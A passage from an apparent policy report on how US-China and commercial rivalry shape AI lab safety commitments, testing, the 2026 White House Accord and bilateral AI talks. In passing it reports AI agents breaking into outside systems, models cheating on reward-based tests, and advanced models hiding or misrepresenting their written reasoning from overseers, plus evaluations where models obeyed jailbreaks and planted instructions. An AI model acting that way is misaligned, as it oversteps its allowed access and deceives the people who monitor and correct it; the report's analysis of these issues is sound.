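It is unclear who the players are in a race between the United States and China. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same level of enmity between every pair of teams, but an American laboratory may mind losing to a Chinese laboratory more than losing to another one in San Francisco.

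Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American laboratory leads a second American one by 0.05 and a Chinese one by 0.3, and that enmity is 0.2 between the American laboratories and 1 between the countries. The second American laboratory will overtake the leader if the leader's safety exceeds 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, and the Chinese one will if it exceeds 0.3/1 = 0.3. To stay ahead of both, the leader must keep its safety at or below 0.25, the limit set by its friendlier rival.

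Doubling the lead over China to 0.6 would not change that unless the two American laboratories first agreed not to undercut each other, in which case the leader could raise its safety to 0.6. A national lead therefore allows more caution only if something also restrains domestic competition. The example is plausible because most laboratories at the frontier are American.

A government could provide that restraint by binding its own companies, but none of these models shows how foreign laboratories would respond. Gan's 27% applies when one of three equal laboratories slows down alone, whereas American companies have most of the world's AI compute, so a binding American rule might achieve much more, or Chinese developers might use the time to catch up. Each government would also have to find out what its own laboratories were doing before it could promise the other anything, which would lengthen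 the delay that leads firms to cheat in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Merging each country's laboratories into a single national project would leave fewer competitors, which makes most of these races safer. It could also raise enmity, because the competitors would then be racing for national power rather than market share. In the table for µ = 2, when everyone's capability is public, the risk is almost the same for five teams with an enmity of 0.5 (45%) as for two teams with an enmity of 1 (42%).

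## Safety commitments, testing and research under competition

Researchers who model technology races often assume that a developer in a hurry takes fewer precautions. The behavior of AI laboratories since 2023 partly fits that assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safety commitments depend on what competitors do, mostly meaning other companies. Politicians more often mention China, usually as a reason not to regulate. Rivalry between the United States and China has helped to attract funding for safety work on cyberattacks, weapons and model theft, but it has done little for work on other dangers and has made some joint research harder.

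### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what safeguards it requires before developing or releasing a model further. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company sorted safeguards into levels and promised to adopt stricter ones whenever a model became capable enough to need them. For example, a model that could help people with modest skills make a biological weapon would need filters to block such requests and better protection against theft.

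Anthropic hoped its competitors would copy the idea. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way it works. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies soon take more interest in that practice.

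Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and governments were also pressing companies for safety policies. Britain asked the leading developers to publish theirs before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Still, competition between companies probably helped the frameworks spread, and no developer cited China as a reason for writing one.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could cause severe harm: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI promises not to release a model with a "high" ability in any of these areas until it has adequate safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first:

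- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- announce the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose 100 people want a model's help to make a weapon, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of them. If a competitor then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 20, most of those 95 people can get help from that model instead. OpenAI's strict safeguards then prevent little harm, but they still annoy legitimate users whose requests they block by mistake.

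The argument holds only if the competitor's model is as useful to an attacker. Under it, the least careful developer can also lower everyone else's standards. In the example, OpenAI could satisfy its fourth condition with safeguards that stop 21 people, so the third condition is the main constraint, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation on a large scale. OpenAI said it would handle that danger through its terms of use instead, a change of priorities rather than a response to a rival.

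The phrase "another frontier AI developer" in OpenAI's clause could refer to an American or Chinese company. The clause fits Chinese developers that release open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, but it would fit an American open-weight model equally well. The pressure OpenAI describes comes from the models on the market, regardless of their country of origin.

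### Anthropic's third policy

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy the promise to pause regardless of what rival developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The 2023 version already included an exception. Anthropic said it might loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a "rogue state" developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

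The company gave three reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot show that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high either, and a laboratory trial takes so long that stronger models are out before it ends.
- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and federal action on safety was slow.
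- **Safeguards that no company can build alone.** RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible".

The first reason has nothing to do with competition, but national rivalry contributes to the other two. American politicians often justify light regulation by pointing to China, and the hackers that a laboratory most needs to keep out work for foreign states. Foreign spying therefore makes a safety promise more expensive to keep, even if the spies' country is far behind in AI.

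Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 in July) describes a collective action problem in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if a careful developer paused while others continued. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". However, the company acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It relaxed its promise because it expected pressure from competitors, before that pressure had forced it to choose.

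What remains are three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safeguards, delaying if necessary |
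| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise is close to the leader's behaviour in the basic race model, where a lead allows the leader to be more cautious. None of the three promises covers the case where a careless competitor is just behind, which is the situation a race is most likely to produce. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but that is a statement of intent.

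A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or one that doubles the pace of AI progress. In July the company clarified that AI tools do not meet the second test if they only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Under the July wording, that finding alone would not put a model over the threshold.

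The new policy is stronger on disclosure. Anthropic must now publish reports on the risks of its models and show the full versions to at least 200 employees. Outside reviewers must also see the reports on its most capable models and comment on them publicly. Outsiders will learn more about the company's decisions but can hold it to fewer fixed promises than before.

Critics see the change as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of such retreats and Amodei's reply. Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, including a delay to Mythos, its dispute with the Pentagon and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. The two lists are compatible, because a company can give up revenue for safety and still decline to promise that it will do so again.

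### Shorter tests and missing resources

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing its o3 model had less than a week, and attributed the pressure to competition with other American companies, namely Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible for tests a computer can run thousands of times, but one person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

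A Chinese company has also hurried OpenAI at least once. On the day of the DeepSeek sell-off in January 2025, Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His statement is unusually direct evidence that Chinese competition affected an American lab's release schedule. But Altman might have responded the same way to a rival product from Google, and he did not say whether OpenAI shortened any safety tests as a result.

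Safety teams also compete with products for computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and former staff told reporters that the team had never received that much. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, did not mention China when he wrote about leaving, but said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

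Companies do not report safety spending separately, so how much they spend is mostly unknown. Government budgets are easier to find, and they are small. Congress allowed the American testing institute up to $10 million for 2024.

### China as a reason not to regulate

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He spent much of the speech on European rules for American technology companies, which he described as burdensome. He also warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments, a clear reference to China, which he presented as the danger if the West accepted burdensome rules.

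The argument came up again in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Mint reported that President Trump asked American companies not to slow down, in order to stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

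David Sacks instead wrote that the companies should slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and should "stop pretending" that they needed permission. He added that caution was in their own interest because they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

Sacks was right that no law obliges a company to train its next model, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Competitors that agree on a slower pace may also be breaking the law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Washington's talk of China therefore has its largest effect on common rules, because it makes it harder for companies to slow down together.

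The 2025 article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues against the idea that a country becomes safer by removing oversight of AI. It disputes three claims: that a country can hold a lasting lead in AI, that fewer rules speed up innovation, and that deregulation improves national security. Against the first claim, it cites the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which fell on one measure from about 9% to 2% in 13 months.

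The figures show that a lead is hard to keep, but not whether deregulation helped or hurt. The same kind of measure has also made Chinese models look closer to American ones than harder tests do. The article's argument about security is stronger. If a poorly protected American model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, Americans are as exposed as anyone, and being ahead of China does not protect them.

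### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after dismissing warnings about AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far, in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

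The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

1. Technical controls on each model during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and hacking that nobody asked for.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes what is wrong.

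*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so two companies could each pass an audit that the other would fail. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

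The signatories set their first deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a timetable for its technical controls by the end of 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), minimum standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the 2026 requirement for an outside auditor by signing a contract with one.

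Competition with China probably helped to keep the Accord voluntary, though it did not produce it. Trump had spent September saying that the United States must not slow down, and promises from companies let him respond to the failures without asking Congress for a law. Commercial rivalry may have made the companies more willing to sign, since each could more easily accept the cost of an audit if its main competitors had to pay for one too. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, have not signed.

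### Doubts inside the laboratories

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem has a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

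Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to cheat if cheating earns a higher score. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so has drawbacks, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

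Axios's sources are anonymous, and nobody has surveyed the staff, so "many" could mean a small minority or most of them. The employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would choose profit over safety. If the companies respond by keeping their best models for internal use, outsiders will have fewer chances to test them. Officials in Beijing would also know less about what American laboratories can do, and could easily overestimate the threat.

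Anthropic's actions that autumn give the report some support. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, or later if he was not satisfied with its security. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was increasing that number to well over 100.

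Amodei called six weeks a significant delay given the fierce competition among the major American companies. Six weeks is about a fifth of China's estimated lag of six to eight months, so the delay could have been much longer without ending the American lead over China. This fits the example with two American laboratories and one Chinese one, in which the closer domestic competitor limits how cautious a laboratory can be.

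Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days as a rule for the whole industry, so the company's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. Part of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new procedure, since Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait. This is one of the few cases where a developer has given figures for both what it will do alone and what it would accept as a common rule.

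Amodei mentions China when he explains why he opposes stopping AI development altogether. He writes that democracies must not allow authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In his account, companies need common rules because they compete with each other, but rivalry with China is a reason to limit how far those rules go.

### The safety work that security pays for

Fear of foreign states has increased some kinds of safety work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. One reason it gave was to stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The better filters also guard against misuse by people with no state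 backing.

Protection against spies can also help against misbehaving AI. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious conduct by insiders, including both employees and its own models. A laboratory that feared only American competitors would have some reason to build such a system, but would probably worry less about attackers with the resources of a state.

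The American government has followed the same priorities. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models for national security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to look for hidden flaws and foreign influence in rivals' models. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

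CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the most direct example of safety research funded because of the rivalry. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When given a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Software agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read, such as an order to send a user's password to a stranger.

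These results are useful to anyone who builds on DeepSeek's weights, including people in China, and DeepSeek's engineers could use them to fix the model. CAISI ran the weights on its own computers, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service, which is the right test for a model anyone can download. The evaluation also had a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, and CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government positions. Chinese developers have less reason to trust safety advice that also promotes their American competitors.

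Other work has lost support. In March 2025 WIRED reported that the American institute's new agreement with outside researchers no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. The Trump administration's domestic politics explain this better than competition with China does. But research on whether a model discriminates between job applicants has little military relevance, so an agency that has to justify its work on national security grounds will find it hard to defend.

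Research into whether a model deceives its developers is somewhere in between. The 2026 break-ins made unintended hacking a security matter, and the Accord covers it. But security officials mostly fund research on what an attacker could do with a model, and tests of a model's abilities may show very little about what it would do on its own.

Rivalry has also made it harder to share this work. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List for allegedly helping China's military. A year earlier, the academy had co-hosted a meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed limits that no AI system should cross. The listing restricts exports to the academy but does not forbid joint papers. However, the NeurIPS dispute showed how cautious lawyers can be about such lists. The American government's test of cyber abilities is classified,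 so foreign scientists who might have found mistakes in it cannot examine it.

### Safety work in China

Chinese companies have made safety promises much like those of Western companies. Zhipu AI was among the 16 developers that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments drawn up by a government-backed Chinese industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, protect data and test their models with simulated attacks.

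In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons, deception, self-copying, and the ability to persuade and manipulate people. Three months earlier, OpenAI had stopped requiring tests for a danger similar to the last of these. None of the models crossed the laboratory's red lines, though many raised some concern.

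In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded eight developers on safety, and none of the three Chinese ones got better than a D. Meta and xAI also got Ds, so the main divide was between the three leading American companies and the other five. This is some evidence that developers under less commercial pressure at the frontier are not automatically more careful.

The Chinese commitments have several causes. They resemble the Seoul text, which suggests imitation of foreign companies, and the industry alliance's role suggests government pressure. Scientific exchange also contributed. When DeepSeek submitted its R1 paper to Nature, the referees asked for more details, and the published version added an account of the model's safety. American or European referees could not have made that request if DeepSeek had published only in China.

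Chinese institutions produced 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025 and American ones 394, according to Stanford's AI Index. Earlier editions searched papers accepted by a handful of leading conferences for keywords on privacy, fairness, explainability, security and safety, and counted the matches. That method gives a paper on keeping hospital records private the same weight as one on whether a model lies to its developers. It also excludes system cards, the reports that companies publish on their own models, which contain much of the American research on frontier risks.

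China's two-to-one lead is also partly due to volume, since NeurIPS now has more authors working in China than in the United States. The count is good evidence that Chinese scientists work on making AI more reliable and secure. It is weak evidence of which country does more to prevent a catastrophe, and it doesn't show whether rivalry made either country do more to prevent one.

### What a test of cause would need

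Most of the evidence so far is what companies and politicians say about their own motives, and both have reasons to blame a competitor. A developer can cite market pressure to excuse shortening its tests, and a politician can cite China to justify opposing a law.

A better test would use the dates of rival releases, which a laboratory does not choose. Researchers could compare how long new models spent in safety testing after a strong release from an American competitor and after one from a Chinese competitor, using models with no such recent release as the baseline. If both kinds of release shortened testing equally, the cause would be competition for customers. If Chinese releases shortened it more than equally strong American ones, national rivalry would probably also be a cause.

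The study would need to measure results as well as days of testing, because automation can make a short test better than a long one. One measure could be the number of serious flaws outsiders found in the first month after release. The study would also have to account for new laws and for accidents, since a break-in can make every company more careful at once.

The small number of frontier models is a further difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual standard of evidence, the true difference must be at least about

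2.8 × σ × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where σ is how much testing times normally vary and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of models in each group. With 15 models in each group and a typical variation of 20 days, the smallest difference that researchers could reliably detect is about 20 days. They could easily miss a Chinese release that took two weeks off an American company's tests.

Nobody outside the laboratories has good records of testing times. The auditors that the Accord requires could collect them, as could the METR evaluators who began working with Anthropic in October, if the companies let them publish the results. Chinese developers have made no similar arrangement, so for now a study of testing times could show how American companies respond to DeepSeek but not how DeepSeek responds to them.

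## The US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, American and Chinese leaders first agreed to hold talks on AI's dangers. Since then their governments have stated in writing that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and have promised regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. One American official's remarks are the only source for a reported understanding on other military decisions. Scientists from the two countries have made more detailed proposals but can't commit their governments to them.

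### Talks under Biden

President Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials first met six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls. At the meeting, they raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

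The governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in 2024. Neither resolution is binding.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States gave up little, because its policy had required human involvement since 2022. China conceded more, since American officials had publicly urged it in May to make such a pledge. But the statement covers only the final decision. A warning produced by AI could still shape what a president believes when he has only a few minutes to act.

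### From Beijing to Washington

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) nevertheless credited the visit with moving AI into a more practical framework for talks between the two governments.

Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue. Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted one because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had announced with 28 countries on 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 came out. Officials had probably started planning the dialogue before either event, so neither is likely to have been the original reason for it.

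The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as calling it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led this session for the United States. Trade officials from the two countries meet often, which makes it easier to keep discussing AI, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the safety talks.

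Trump and Xi endorsed a permanent dialogue and an incident channel at the White House on 24 September. The two governments' accounts are close but use different names for the technology. The White House wrote that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. This could cause confusion because outside the Trump administration "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability, so an "SI incident" could sound much rarer than an "AI incident".

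China's list also commits the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices at their next meeting for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

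Six days later, three days before Trump and Xi met, Washington extended its chip rules to cover computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting, but Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks and the Chinese account omits them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Both leaders evidently preferred not to raise the dispute at the meeting.

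Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention the incident channel, testing or the armed forces. The White House then published *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026) on 20 November. That day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

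| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "SI Dialogue", next exchange by November 2026 (written) | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November 2026 (written) | Who attends and how often |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" (written) | For "AI incidents" (written) | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent expected it (speech) | Not in the Shenzhen account | Which tests, and how much detail |
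| Human role in military decisions | Bessent said the presidents agreed on it (interview) | Xi called for human control of AI in general | Which decisions, and what role |

Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November. The Korea Times had suggested that the "next exchange" might be the Shenzhen meeting itself, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. So the governments may consider the promise kept, although a conversation between presidents can't settle how to test a model.

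Bessent described the military understanding in more than one way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that a human must be involved before any "major military operation" begins. If an officer ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the attack would satisfy the second version but not the first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

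That day, the leaders issued a written declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, reaffirming that nobody can win a nuclear war and agreeing to discuss reducing nuclear risks. They could also have put a sentence on military AI in writing. Its absence suggests that they had not settled the wording or did not want to be bound by it.

The G20 summit near Miami will take place on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek report based on the Associated Press. Trump and Xi are likely to meet there for the fourth time since May.

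### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has published a design for the channel. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

Suppose that a Californian laboratory is testing an AI agent on a simulated network, and a wrong setting connects it to the real internet. The agent breaks into the maintenance system of a power company in Jiangsu, on China's coast. Engineers there see an intruder working from American servers. A useful channel would then work roughly like this:

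1. The laboratory notices, stops the agent and saves its records.
2. It informs the American government.
3. Officials decide whether the event is serious enough to report.
4. They send Beijing the time of the break-in, the addresses of the servers, the systems the agent reached and any changes it made, and state that nobody ordered it.
5. Chinese officials confirm receipt and pass the details to the power company, which compares them with its own records and shuts out the intruder.
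6. The two sides answer each other's questions and later exchange an account of the cause.

The Chinese side would have a reason to believe the message, because a spy who wanted to stay in the network would not reveal his servers and points of entry. The company could use that information to lock him out. The Americans would not have to reveal the model's weights or how the laboratory trained it.

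Some invented numbers show how much a message could matter. Suppose that Chinese analysts at first see a 50% chance that the break-in is a deliberate attack. They expect a prompt and accurate message after 80% of accidents, but after only 10% of attacks, when the attacker uses it as cover. If the message arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

If no message arrives, the same calculation gives an 82% chance of an attack. Without a channel, the analysts would have had no reason to expect a message, and their estimate would have stayed at 50%. A channel that one side fails to use can therefore make an accident look more like an attack.

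The second step is a weak point, because the government can't report what a company hasn't told it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and American government sites. The Australian break-in happened in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A US-China channel would have been no use during those three months. These incidents came from companies developing and testing commercial products, so the governments now need a channel partly because of risks that commercial competition helped create.

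For a channel to work, the receiving side also has to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. A channel staffed by technical specialists might work better, because a specialist can accept a list of server addresses without making a political concession.

The two governments have the strongest common interest in reporting accidents that cross borders and attacks by criminals who use either country's models. They have less reason to report a dangerous failure that stays inside a laboratory, because the report could reveal what an unreleased model can do. Neither would report its own cyberattacks.

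### The case for talking and the doubts

Trump wants to keep the American lead in AI. He said in September that he did not want to put "brakes" on AI or open up American work while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. But he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. The day after the meeting he said the two countries could develop safeguards together and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

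These positions are compatible as long as the safeguards don't slow AI development. An incident channel doesn't slow it, which may be why the channel was the most concrete result of the September summit. The governments have not announced any talks about a shared limit on how fast laboratories improve their models, which would slow development.

Bessent says that talks should guard against shared dangers and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, but that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences. He also calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. If he is right about those models, the United States has a practical reason to discuss safeguards with the Chinese government.

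Xi presents human control as a common interest. He also wants the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to the Hindustan Times article *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*. That would be hard to reconcile with American chip controls, so Beijing's idea of cooperation probably includes access to technology as well as safety. The two sides disagreed over the same issue in Geneva.

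Several Chinese analysts expect little change in American policy. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that summits will not alter Washington's choice to compete. The trade scholar Cui Fan told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent says much the same openly. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful about working-level and military contacts, which he thinks in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) could make relations more stable than personal diplomacy between the two presidents.

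Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China. She said Beijing can see that American officials are fighting among themselves and doesn't know whom to talk to. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to worsen after January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress and may push for stricter chip controls. If relations do worsen, either side could easily drop an agreement known only from Bessent's recollection.

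Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He supports the idea behind the military understanding, but thinks that commanders under pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations unless the limits are clear. He also complains that there are few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Officials could work on such scenarios in the dialogue without revealing anything about their own weapons.

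### Meetings of scientists

Unofficial meetings have been more specific than official ones. Since 2023, leading Chinese and Western scientists have met in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University.

- **October 2023, near Oxford:** the scientists asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
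- **March 2024, Beijing:** they proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or deceive its makers.
- **September 2024, Venice:** they called for international emergency plans and for research on how to verify safety claims.
- **July 2025, Shanghai:** they asked governments to agree on limits that outsiders can check.

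The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. Brookings and Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese security specialists together to discuss military AI since 2019, five years before Biden and Xi's nuclear statement.

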